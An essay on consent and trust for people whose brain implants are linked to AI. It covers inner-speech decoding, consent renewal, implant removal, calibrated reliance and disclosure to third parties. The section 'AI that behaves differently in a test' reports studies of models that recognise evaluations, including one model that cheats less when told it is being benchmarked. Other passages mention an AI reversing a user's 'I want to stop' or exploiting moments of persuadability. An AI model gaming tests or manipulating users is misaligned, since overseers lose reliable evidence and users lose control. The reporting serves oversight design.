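*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) proposes a mathematical model of how much a person linked to an AI can really consent to. The paper compares two ways for people to keep up with AI, brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids (brain tissue grown from stem cells). In the model, "consent authenticity" means that a person's decisions remain their own, without undue influence from outside systems.

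The model starts with Φ_H, the amount of information a natural brain can process, and adds ΔΦ′, the amount the machine can process. The total has no upper limit, because engineers can keep improving the machine. Kitamura then assumes that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's own brain. This leaves three cases:

- If the machine does all the processing, there is no consent.
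- If the brain does all of it, consent can't exceed what the brain can process, Φ_H.
- If they share it, the brain still has to handle the information that passes between them, I_flow, and it can't handle more than its own capacity.

In the shared case, the amount of processing for consent per unit of time is

I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

Here g increases with both quantities. The machine's capacity, ΔΦ′, does not appear on the right-hand side, so improving the machine does not raise the limit.

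Suppose a woman needs ten minutes to think through a serious decision and spends eight hours a day doing only that. She can consider 48 decisions a day. If her AI makes 480 a day, she can give considered consent to 10% of them. If the AI becomes ten times faster and makes 4,800 a day, she can give it to only 1%.

The derivation follows from its assumptions, but Kitamura doesn't specify g or measure any of the quantities, so the model can't show where the limit lies. The assumption about the brain is also doubtful. On the extended mind view, something outside the brain can be part of a person's mind, and *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* treats permanent brain implants as prime candidates for this. If that is right, some processing in the device could count as the person's own.

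Another, more ordinary counterexample is a patient who understands a consent form only with an interpreter's help. She has relied on processing outside her brain, and her consent is still valid. Kitamura could reply that the interpreter only prepares the decision and the patient's brain then makes it. That reply is reasonable, but whether it works depends on what "directly determines" covers, which the model leaves open.

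It is also not enough for the processing to take place in the brain. Alice's contentment arises in her own brain, and so would her decision to keep the device, but her consent is doubtful because the AI has interfered with that brain without telling her. Kitamura lists outside interference with decisions among the risks the model does not yet include.

The model's definition of organoids also favours them. It counts added tissue as part of the brain, so consent can grow without limit as the tissue grows. Kitamura concludes that a BCI alone will eventually be insufficient. But if the added tissue did most of the thinking, it would be just as unclear whose consent it was. Kitamura treats this as a separate risk to identity. Joining organoids and BCIs to a human brain is still a task for future research.

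People can consider only a limited number of decisions. This more modest point doesn't depend on the assumption about the brain. If an AI acts often, its user has to consent to kinds of action instead of to each one.

### Consent to being read

People who use a speech BCI agree to let software decode what they try to say, but they may not have agreed to let it decode what they say silently to themselves. Researchers used to have some reason to think that software would rarely decode this silent speech from implants in the motor cortex. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* stated that imagined speech was likely to largely bypass the brain areas that control speaking.

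In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues found otherwise in four BrainGate participants, including T15, the man with ALS who uses his implant at home. Inner speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech but weaker, about half as strong in T12, a 68-year-old woman with ALS. Three participants then imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a decoder worked in real time.

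| Vocabulary | Participants | Words decoded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | T12, T15 and T16 | 24%, 14% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | T15 and T16 | 26% to 54% |

With the large vocabulary, the decoder got about three-quarters of the words right at best and fewer than half at worst. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining took less effort and looked more natural. Decoding inner speech could benefit people who choose it.

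The researchers also tested whether they could decode inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. T12 memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. Decoders could identify each arrow's direction better than chance from her brain activity before she moved, probably because she was silently repeating "up, right, up". They could not do this when she memorised only one arrow, or when she saw the sequence as a line drawing. In another task, T15 and T16 silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

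Free thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. For T15, the decoder produced an average of 22 words after such prompts and about 6 when he was trying to clear his mind. Those 6 words could have been stray thoughts or decoding errors, so anyone who treated such a transcript as a record of his thoughts could attribute to him things he never thought. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the transcripts, partly to protect privacy and partly because they could not tell whether the words were representative.

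A consent form can no longer accurately promise that an implant will pick up only attempted speech, because even a decoder trained only on attempted speech recognised inner speech better than chance. The study had only four participants, so it can't show how well decoding inner speech would work in other people, and nobody in the study could decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

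Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the first, they trained a decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. This is possible because the motor cortex also signals whether a person is trying to speak, along what they call a "motor-intent" dimension. The decoder remained accurate for attempted speech and mostly ignored inner speech, but they tested it only on recorded data.

The second safeguard, for people who want to use inner speech, was an imagined password, "chittychittybangbang". The researchers chose it because it sounds complex and people rarely say it. T12 imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the password first and once without, and the system was supposed to produce text only after the password. It responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). This is a very good result for a first test, but with so few trials the true error rate could be nearly 7%. T12 was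 also following prompts from a 50-word vocabulary rather than thinking freely at home.

The password blocks the output but does not stop the recording. The software has to keep decoding to notice the password, and anyone who had the raw recordings could run them through a different decoder that has no password lock. Future decoders could also extract more from the same recordings than today's can. Consent to being read should therefore cover who stores the recordings, for how long, and whether anyone may decode them again for a new purpose.

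A 2024 analysis of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies by the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, found that nearly all had complete control over the data their users provided, according to Scientific American. Courts and legislatures have begun to intervene. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports that in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to erase a former senator's brain data. But erasing a recording doesn't remove what an AI has already learned from it, so users should be able to refuse training on their data without losing use of the device.

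### One-time, renewed and separate consent

Chandra, Ramaprasad and Rangaswamy (2026) argue in *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* that doctors should revisit consent regularly because BCIs can change people's moods and make them dependent over time. They don't specify when. For a brain-AI link, a major update to the AI would be an obvious time. Another approach is to ask for separate consent to each category of action, such as decoding speech, sending messages or stimulating the brain.

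| Type of consent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before surgery | The person gives it before the link can influence them | It soon describes an AI that no longer exists |
| Again at each major update | The person knows the current system from experience | They may depend on the link too much to refuse |
| By category of action | They can refuse one use and keep the rest | Permissions can combine in ways they didn't expect |

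Asking users to consent again after each major update requires a definition of "major". If the developer updated the AI every week and asked each time, the user would face 52 requests a year and probably stop reading them. But a developer allowed to decide which updates mattered would have a reason to call most of them minor. It would be safer to have a fixed rule, which could count an update as major if it lets the AI read a new kind of signal, take a new kind of action, share data with someone new or change how it stimulates the brain. An independent tester could also run the old and new versions on the same few hundred situations and treat the update as major if their behaviour differed by more than an agreed amount.

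Refusing an update also has to be a real option. If a woman speaks through her link and the company switches off the old version when she declines the new one, she must accept the update or lose the ability to speak. A company can't maintain every old version forever, partly because each would need ongoing security fixes. But it could keep the previous version running for a set period, and keep a simple decoder without a general AI available for as long as the implant works.

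Separate consent better suits how people make decisions, since someone may be happy to let an AI draft emails but not to let it read their mood. However, an AI with both permissions could time its suggestions for moments when the user is easily persuaded. Users should be asked explicitly about such combinations, or data collected for one purpose should not, by default, be used for another.

Categories of permitted actions can also grow. Tom Oxley of Synchron wonders whether a user will one day switch on a feature that then acts for them without their consent. Permission to correct wrong selections on a screen covers each correction, even if the user didn't approve it individually, but it doesn't cover buying what the software predicts they will want.

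No known study has compared these types of consent in BCI users. It is probably most sensible to obtain consent by category before surgery and renew consent for a category whenever an update changes it. A yearly conversation would catch gradual changes in the person that no single update caused.

### People who can speak only through the device

Some of the people who could gain most from a BCI can't consent to one. *Neurorights in the Constitution* points out that people with ALS who are locked in, meaning fully conscious but unable to communicate, can't give informed consent. Chandra and colleagues note that some locked-in patients may not want a BCI despite its benefits, so it isn't safe to assume they would agree.

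ALS usually gets worse gradually, so doctors can often ask about an implant while the patient can still speak or type. The patient could record whether they would want one, which uses they would accept and when they would want it switched off. If nobody asked in time, a relative or court might first allow a scalp device, which needs no surgery. If the patient could reliably answer yes or no with it, doctors could then ask them about the implant.

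Once someone has a link, their answer to "Do you want to keep it?" may pass through the AI, which could reverse the answer, as the language model did with "I want to stop". Where possible, the person should answer by a route that bypasses the AI. T17, the fourth participant in the inner-speech study, can move only his eyes but uses them to communicate, so someone in his position could withdraw consent without using the implant.

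If there is no other route, the clinician should turn off the AI's suggestions and ask both "Do you want to continue?" and "Do you want to stop?" A decoder that tends to produce "yes" will then give contradictory answers. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right 94% of the time. Asking on different days makes independent errors more likely. If the answers remain mixed, the clinician should not treat them as consent to anything new.

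### Illness, work and military orders

Illness puts pressure on patients to consent even when other people don't. In *Co-designing an interactive artificial intelligent system with post-stroke patients and caregivers*, the idea of a brain implant scared most of the people interviewed, but two were willing because they felt they had nothing to lose. One participant would agree if there were no other way to regain autonomy and the doctors guaranteed risk-free surgery and a return to walking, which no doctor could honestly do.

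People with few alternatives can still give valid consent; otherwise, nobody who was seriously ill could agree to treatment. But they are more likely to mistake research for treatment, which ethicists call therapeutic misconception. One trial participant quoted by Vooijs and colleagues "did not really focus on the end" because he was hoping for relief. A clinician can check for this misconception by asking the person to explain, in their own words, what will happen to the device when the trial ends.

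Workers and soldiers would face pressure from people with power over them. No employer or army is publicly known to require a brain implant, so this is speculation about future links. However, the European Institute of Bioethics' *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces* already mentions uses in warfare. A soldier who refused an implant might lose a posting or a promotion. If he accepted, the army would get much of the benefit, while he would bear the surgical risk and might need the implant maintained long after he left. He might stay in the army to keep the link working.

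Employers could pressure office staff to accept a link without ordering them to. If linked staff finished their work in half the time, managers might expect that speed from everyone, and a person who refused the link could lose their job. This is a strong reason not to make an implant a condition of employment. A removable headset is less worrying because a worker can take it off at the end of a shift, but the employer might still see the recordings.

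An ethics board could ask whether the person can keep the same pay and rank without the link, and whether someone outside the chain of command obtains the consent. The European Institute of Bioethics wants legislation to separate treatment from enhancement. This distinction is useful because a healthy soldier has no illness to weigh against the risks of surgery.

### Switching off and surgical removal

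The power to withdraw means little if withdrawing is dangerous. A patient has the right to end a treatment, but doctors have a duty not to perform harmful procedures. *The ethics of explantation* explains that removing an implant brings the two into conflict, because ending one intervention requires another. Switching off the device often avoids this conflict, because the person stops using the link at once and can decide about surgery later.

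Switching off can do harm too. Vooijs and colleagues describe a few people with Parkinson's disease who became dangerously ill, some of them close to death, after losing brain stimulation. Switching off a BCI that only reads from the brain is unlikely to cause such a reaction, but switching off one that stimulates the brain might. An emergency stop has to work immediately, but someone leaving for good may need doctors to reduce the stimulation in stages. A person who speaks through a link also needs another way to communicate before anyone turns it off.

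Some patients don't want to give up their implant. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications, of which 83% gave medical complications as a reason for removal, most often infection. The review includes the argument that consent to an implant doesn't cover its removal. A patient who knew about the risk of infection before surgery can still refuse to have an infected device taken out. Some ethicists call removal "forced explantation" when patients feel they have no influence over the decision.

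Only seven of the 100 publications were about BCIs, and most dealt with brain stimulators, so the medical figures may not apply to a brain-AI link. None discussed privacy or data in relation to removal. This is a serious omission for a link, because the company can keep years of recordings after a surgeon removes the electrodes.

### Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three. She couldn't go to the supermarket alone and hardly left the house, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She received the seizure-prediction implant at the Royal Melbourne Hospital in November 2010, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* She is probably Patient 6, who said the device "became me".

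NeuroVista's trial then ended for lack of money. Leggett didn't want to lose the implant, and she and her husband looked into taking out a second mortgage to keep it. According to the Star-Telegram, she was "forced" to have it removed, while Vooijs and colleagues say that she eventually consented, though reluctantly. These accounts are compatible, because she agreed to the operation but wasn't offered what she wanted, a working device with continued support. She described switching it off as the start of "a mourning period", and Vooijs and colleagues report that she felt confused, disoriented and anxious after the removal.

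*How I became myself after merging with a computer*, the academic paper on her case, raises the question of whether such a close union of person and machine creates human rights issues. Some ethicists argue that she had become a new, "symbiotic" person, whose separate consent the doctors needed before they removed the device. Whether or not she was a new person, she should have had a say, because after years of living with the device she could value it in a way she couldn't have before. But even a firm right to refuse removal would have left her with a device that no longer received updates or technical care. She most needed a commitment, made before surgery, about what would happen if the money ran out.

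### Second Sight's users

The American company Second Sight sold the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people crude artificial vision. It began to phase out the device in 2019 and nearly collapsed soon afterwards, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. More than 350 people had received the implant. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes obsolete tech leaves patients in the dark* reports that one of them, Ross Doerr, said the company contacted none of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020.

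A retinal implant can fail without warning. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station, Strickland and Harris report in *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*. Once support ended, people whose implants still worked could lose their artificial vision, possibly for good, if a single wire broke, according to Science Friday.

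A link between a brain and an AI may depend on two companies, so it could fail even if the implant maker stays in business. The AI developer might withdraw its model, raise the price or go bankrupt. If Bradford Smith lost access to Grok, he could still use his implant to move a cursor and type. Someone whose implant worked only with one AI would lose all use of it. A link should therefore have a basic mode that runs without the AI developer's servers.

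Researchers disagree about how much they owe participants after a trial. Some argue that researchers must keep supporting anyone who benefits, because participants take on surgical risk for the sake of science. Others fear that a duty of lifelong care would make many trials unaffordable. Cost is a much weaker objection to funding removal than to funding lifelong support. One study in the review put the average cost of removing a brain stimulator at $12,729. At that price, a reserve to cover 350 people would be about $4.5 million, which is small compared with the $252 million Merge Labs launched with. Removing a more complex implant might cost several times as much, but a company could still set the money aside before the first operation.

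### What to settle before implantation

The person, the clinic and the companies should agree on the following in writing while the person can still refuse without losing anything:

- **Limits on the AI:** what it may read, do, share and stimulate, and which of these need separate consent.
- **Updates:** which changes require new consent, who judges them, and how long the old version will remain available.
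- **Inner speech:** whether the device can pick it up, what prevents unwanted output, and who could decode the recordings later.
- **A way to say no:** how the person can withdraw without the AI's help, including if they lose the ability to speak or move.
- **Changes in the person:** what they would count as a good or bad result, and whom they trust to raise concerns if their wishes seem to change.
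- **Switching off:** who can do it, whether it must be gradual, and how the person will communicate afterwards.
- **Removal:** what surgery can and can't take out, what happens if the person refuses it, and who pays.
- **Loss of support:** who will maintain the implant if either company fails, where the money is, and which functions will work without the AI.
- **Data after leaving:** what the companies will erase, and what AI models trained on the recordings will retain.

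## Setting how far the user should rely on the AI

Even a person who sets careful limits before surgery will have to decide every day how much of the AI's work to check. The woman whose agent arranges dinner with her sister could check every message and payment, but then the agent wouldn't save her much effort. If she checks nothing, she may not find out that it invited the wrong person until that person arrives.

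### Relying too much and too little

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability at the task justifies. The idea comes from research on automation, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They describe people relying on automation both too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

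*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Good results don't prove that someone avoids both. A person who accepts all the advice of an AI that is right 95% of the time will do well overall, but will also accept all its mistakes.

People can rely on an AI too much and too little in the same session. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Out of every 100 pieces of advice, participants rejected about 21 of the 75 correct ones and only about 10 of the 25 incorrect ones. They therefore responded correctly to about 64, compared with 75 if they had accepted everything. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. An overall score doesn't separate the two kinds of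 error, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

Lee and See add that trust should vary with the task and the moment. An AI may draft messages well but manage a calendar badly. The decoder's performance also varies because, as Chen and colleagues point out, brain signals change after calibration. When the decoder performs poorly, the user should rely less on the whole link, even if the AI works as well as before.

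### The cues people use to judge an adviser

Lee and See sort the evidence for trusting a machine into performance (how well it has worked), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, mention further evidence that people can use in conversation, including how expert and likeable an adviser seems, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether they contradict themselves or something the listener already knows.

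Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen has most of these cues. If the AI acts directly on a decoded intention, the user sees only the action. The user has no text to check for contradictions, and sees no reasons or level of confidence unless the designers display them. An AI that stimulated the brain could even hide the source of its advice. For example, a person might feel uneasy about an invitation without knowing why.

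If the AI communicates without words, its past performance is the cue most likely to remain available, but only if the user finds out how things turned out. One advantage of losing words is that the AI would find it hard to flatter the user with a single pulse. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### BrainNet

The closest experiment to judging an adviser through a direct link used people as the advisers. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) connected healthy people in five groups of three, who sat in separate rooms and played a simplified version of Tetris. In each group, the Receiver decided whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fill. The two Senders could see the gap and gave advice.

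Each Sender looked at one of two lights flashing at different rates, and an EEG cap detected which one. The answer reached the Receiver as a magnetic pulse to the back of the head. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash of light, which meant "rotate", and a weak pulse produced no flash. The Receiver then made the decision using the same kind of flashing lights. The Senders saw the result and advised again, so the Receiver could correct a mistake.

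On average, the groups got 13 of 16 trials right (81.25%), compared with 8 expected from guessing. The software made one Sender unreliable by passing on the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 trials. Over the session, the Receivers' decisions followed the reliable Sender more closely, but there was no similar increase for the unreliable one.

The gain from this learning was modest. Assuming no other errors, the two Senders agreed in 6 trials and disagreed in 10. A Receiver who picked between them at random would get all 6 of the agreed trials right and, on average, 5 of the others. That total of 11 is two fewer than the groups got. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the five groups to measure the trend, so the trend doesn't show that every Receiver learned.

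In BrainNet, each pulse carried one bit, and safety guidelines required eight seconds between pulses. A screen showed the Receivers whose answer each pulse carried, and they saw the result after every trial. They could not have worked out who was reliable from the flashes alone. BrainNet therefore shows that people can learn which source to trust when advice reaches them by brain stimulation, as long as they know where it came from and soon find out whether it was right.

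This experiment is weak evidence about trusting an AI. The bad Sender's messages were wrong more often than right, which a Receiver can notice quickly. An AI that was wrong once in 100 actions would have an 85% chance of making no errors in 16 trials. The Senders also shared the Receiver's goal and could not argue. People may also treat an AI differently from a person. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants accepted advice from an AI 83% of the time and from a person 65% of the time.

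### Advice without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people aren't told whether the advice they received was right. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the early conversations, some chatbots were always right and others were always wrong.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted advice from the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and from the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the reliable chatbot gained no advantage from its perfect record.

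Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, 61% of those whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer to the fifth question, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because participants had felt unsure about that question and the researchers had told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. Participants noticed that the chatbot was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or trying to mislead them. That distinction matters a great deal for a linked person, who needs to check an AI that makes mistakes but disconnect one that deceives them.

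### When to skip a check

A simple rule is to accept an action unchecked if

chance of an error × cost of the error < cost of checking

Suppose the woman's agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and each check takes her 1 minute. A wrong grocery order would take her 50 minutes to fix. The expected loss from not checking is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 minutes, less than the 1 minute a check takes, so she should accept the order without checking it. If the agent cancels her carer's visit by mistake, she spends the night in her chair, which she considers as bad as losing 500 minutes. The expected loss from not checking is then 5 minutes, so she should check any cancellation.

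At 200 actions a day, she should expect two errors a day. The rule directs her checking to the errors that would hurt most. If 190 of the actions are like the grocery order and 10 are like the carer's visit, and her checks catch every error, her day looks like this:

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
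| Nothing | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| Only the 10 costly actions | 10 | 95 | 105 |

Users will miss some errors when they check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected only 39% of the wrong advice. If she did no better, checking the carer's visit would save her about 2 minutes instead of 5. That check would still be worth making, but checking an action whose error costs 200 minutes no longer would be. Participants also rejected 28% of the correct advice. At these rates, she would block about 55 correct actions a day and catch, on average, fewer than one of the two errors. People would presumably reject less advice from an AI that is nearly always right, but a clinic should still measure how well the user checks before relying on her checks.

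She also has to estimate the error rate, and a short record is poor evidence of it. If she has checked *n* actions of one kind and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Before she stops checking grocery orders, she needs evidence that the rate is below 2%, which takes 150 checks in a row without an error. For the carer's visit, the rate must be below 0.2%, which takes 1,500 checks. If an error would lose her 50,000 minutes, she would need 150,000 checks, or more than two years at 200 a day. She could hardly collect that much evidence about actions such as selling her home, so she should keep checking them however well the agent has done.

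### Why a good record may not carry over

Even 1,500 checks without an error cover only the situations that arose. Suppose something unusual, such as a power cut, affects one action in 1,000, and the agent gets half of those actions wrong but makes no other errors. A record of 1,500 actions then has a 47% chance of containing no errors.

The record also leaves out errors the woman doesn't notice. If a message hurts a friend's feelings and the friend says nothing, she will count it as a success. If she notices only one error in five, an apparent error rate of 1% is really 5%, and the expected loss on a grocery order rises from 0.5 to 2.5 minutes, so she should have been checking those orders all along. A weekly review of the agent's actions would catch more of these errors if someone she trusts also asked the people affected.

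An update can make the record out of date overnight. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5's behaviour changed dramatically between tests in mid-August and early October 2025, although the version name and interface stayed the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found shifts that lasted for days in daily tests of several chatbots. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave much more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out. The daily tests covered political judgements rather than actions on anyone's behalf, but they show that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

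Some changes are also hard to detect by asking questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One model could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share of the advice grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked normal until that share reached 90%. Companies sometimes shorten a model's reasoning to save money, so a link could get worse without any change to the model itself. Because Kaplan caused these changes on purpose, the experiment can't show how common they are in commercial products.

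The safest response is to restart the count of checks after every significant update or change of settings. This depends on the provider announcing them.

### Losing the skill to check

A user who relies on an AI for long enough may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

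The most direct evidence comes from Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Bianet's *Yapay zeka kullanan çalışanlarda beceri kaybı kaygısı* describes a study comparing the three months before an AI detection system arrived with the three months after, looking only at procedures the doctors performed without it. The share of these procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients. But a drop of about a fifth is large for such experienced doctors, and it appeared within months.

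People who use AI while learning a task may never acquire the skill. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had 52 software engineers work with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. According to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, the AI users had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill a supervisor needs most.

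The AI's design affects how well users perform without it. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores in maths practice by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. An AI tutor designed to make students work on the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores.

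None of these people had a brain link. A linked person might lose skills faster, because the AI would be available all day and harder to put aside. The woman could plan one dinner a month herself, using only a simple decoder, and compare her plan with the agent's. This would keep her in practice and show her whether she could still manage if the agent failed.

### AI that behaves differently in a test

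Testing the AI thoroughly before anyone uses it may not spare a clinic months of checking, because many models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of all six models they studied differed between the two. At least 94% of the models' responses in a test contained no sign that they had recognised it. They also cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its responses too often mentioned being tested.

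Recognising a test can make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

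A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. One explanation is that they misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they realised it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately.

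Even a developer may not know in which direction its own test results are biased. Anthropic's investigators found that in 43% of the audit transcripts for another of its models, Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested had affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed.

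The AI's actions in real use are better evidence of how a link will behave than tests before use, though those tests can still reveal serious faults. Reviewers should pick actions at random after the AI has carried them out, so that it can't predict which ones they will review.

### Widening reliance in steps

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues tended to trust the AI from the start and became cautious only after seeing it fail. A link should therefore begin with little freedom and gain more as evidence builds. No known study has tested a sequence like the one below in BCI users. The numbers in it come from the grocery order and the carer's visit. Each kind of action moves through the steps separately.

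| Step | What the AI may do | What the user checks | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make suggestions | Every suggestion, after first deciding for herself | The AI is usually right when the two disagree |
| 2 | Act once she confirms | Every action | She catches nearly all planted errors and finds no real ones in 150 checks |
| 3 | Carry out actions of this kind alone if errors are cheap to undo | Ten a day, chosen at random afterwards | She finds no errors in 1,500 checks |
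| 4 | Carry out costlier actions of this kind alone | A random sample, plus anything unusual | The gravest actions never reach this step |

At ten checks a day, step 3 takes at least five months. A user in a hurry could do more checks each day. She could also decide that an action isn't worth the effort of checking and leave it at step 2 permanently.

Some signs should send a kind of action back to step 2:

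- **More errors:** she finds three or more in a week of random checks. With a true error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the rate had risen to 5%, it would happen in about 69%.
- **One serious error:** the AI does something she would never have allowed, even if its average is still good.
- **A different system:** the provider updates the AI or changes its settings, or the decoder starts to misread her more often.
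- **Weaker checking:** she misses planted errors that she used to catch, or does the task noticeably worse without the AI.
- **Hidden errors:** someone else discovers mistakes that she had no way of noticing.
- **A change in her life:** she moves house, changes carers or becomes ill, so the old record no longer describes her situation.

When more checking is needed, the software should require it automatically, under rules the user agreed to beforehand, because by then she may depend on the AI too much to want it. She should also be able to go back to more checking whenever she likes, without giving a reason. Only the affected actions need to change. If the AI starts getting grocery orders wrong, she can go back to confirming those while it continues to choose the menu.

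## What other people need in order to trust a linked person and the provider

A user who has watched her AI order groceries without a mistake for five months has good evidence about it. Her sister, her bank and her employer haven't seen that evidence, and they can't see what passes between her brain and the AI. When she promises them something, they have to guess how much of the promise came from her and how much from the AI.

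Social trust is the confidence that other people and institutions have in linked persons and in the companies that run their links. It is a separate problem from the user's own reliance on the link, because other people's interests may differ from hers. An AI that serves her perfectly might help her bluff them, and whatever they tell her may reach the AI and its developer.

What they need to know depends on why they rely on her words.

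| What she does | Why others rely on it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise | They expect her to keep it | She approved it and will stand by it |
| Testifies in court | It comes from her own memory | The AI added nothing to her account |
| Votes | It is her own choice | Nobody chose for her |
| Gives a medical instruction | Someone competent takes responsibility for it | How often such advice is right, and who checked it |

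The news site Quartz suggests that patients may one day have to ask their doctor whether her advice comes from her own knowledge or from a mix of human and AI. The mix might well be better, so the patient mainly needs to know how reliable it is and which qualified person is responsible for it. A court needs to know whether the AI changed a witness's account. If she remembers a purple taxi and the AI that completes her sentences makes it black, because black taxis are more common, her testimony has lost the detail that mattered. Voting is harder still, because a record proving that a linked person's vote was her own could also reveal how she voted.

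### A linked official buys electricity

Suppose a city official with ALS, who speaks through a link, is negotiating a ten-year contract to buy 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. She tells the power company's negotiator that the city can pay £90 per megawatt-hour. He can't tell whether she composed that sentence herself, picked it from a list or approved an offer that the AI calculated.

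In one respect this is nothing new. Officials have always arrived with figures from economists and sentences from lawyers, and the other side rarely asks who thought of them. The city has to honour the offer because she had the authority to make it and meant to make it. The negotiator therefore doesn't need a full account of her thinking, but he does need to know several things:

- **Authority:** whether the city will honour offers she makes through the link, and up to what amount.
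- **Approval:** whether she approves each offer before the voice speaks it, or the AI may make offers within limits she has set.
- **Mistakes:** how long she has to withdraw an offer that the decoder got wrong.
- **Recipients:** who receives and stores what he says, and whether the same AI also advises his competitors.
- **Outside interests:** whether the AI's developer or its owners would gain from a particular result.
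- **Analysis of him:** whether the AI studies his voice or face for signs that he is bluffing.

He would probably think about approval before he thought about who receives what he says, but the recipients could harm him more. If he accidentally reveals that his company would accept £85, a human adviser on her side would have to keep that confidential. But an AI developer might store the remark, and its other customers might include three cities that are negotiating with him next month.

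He has no claim to her brain recordings or her medical history. Neither would tell him whether the offer is good.

### Disclosure, records, breaks and audits

The simplest remedy is to tell him about the link. Quartz thinks it logical that people should disclose their use of AI-powered brain interfaces. But a duty to disclose an implant would force disabled people to reveal a medical fact, and telling him only that the official has a brain implant would answer none of his questions. Telling him that the official uses an AI that drafts offers, and that its developer stores the conversation, would answer two of them. He may also have an AI on his laptop, so a fair rule would cover AI assistance on both sides, whether it reaches the person through an electrode or a screen.

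Even then, a general label does her some harm. If he discounts everything she says because an AI might have written it, he also discounts the sentences she composed with great effort. Labelling only the offers the AI drafted would be fairer.

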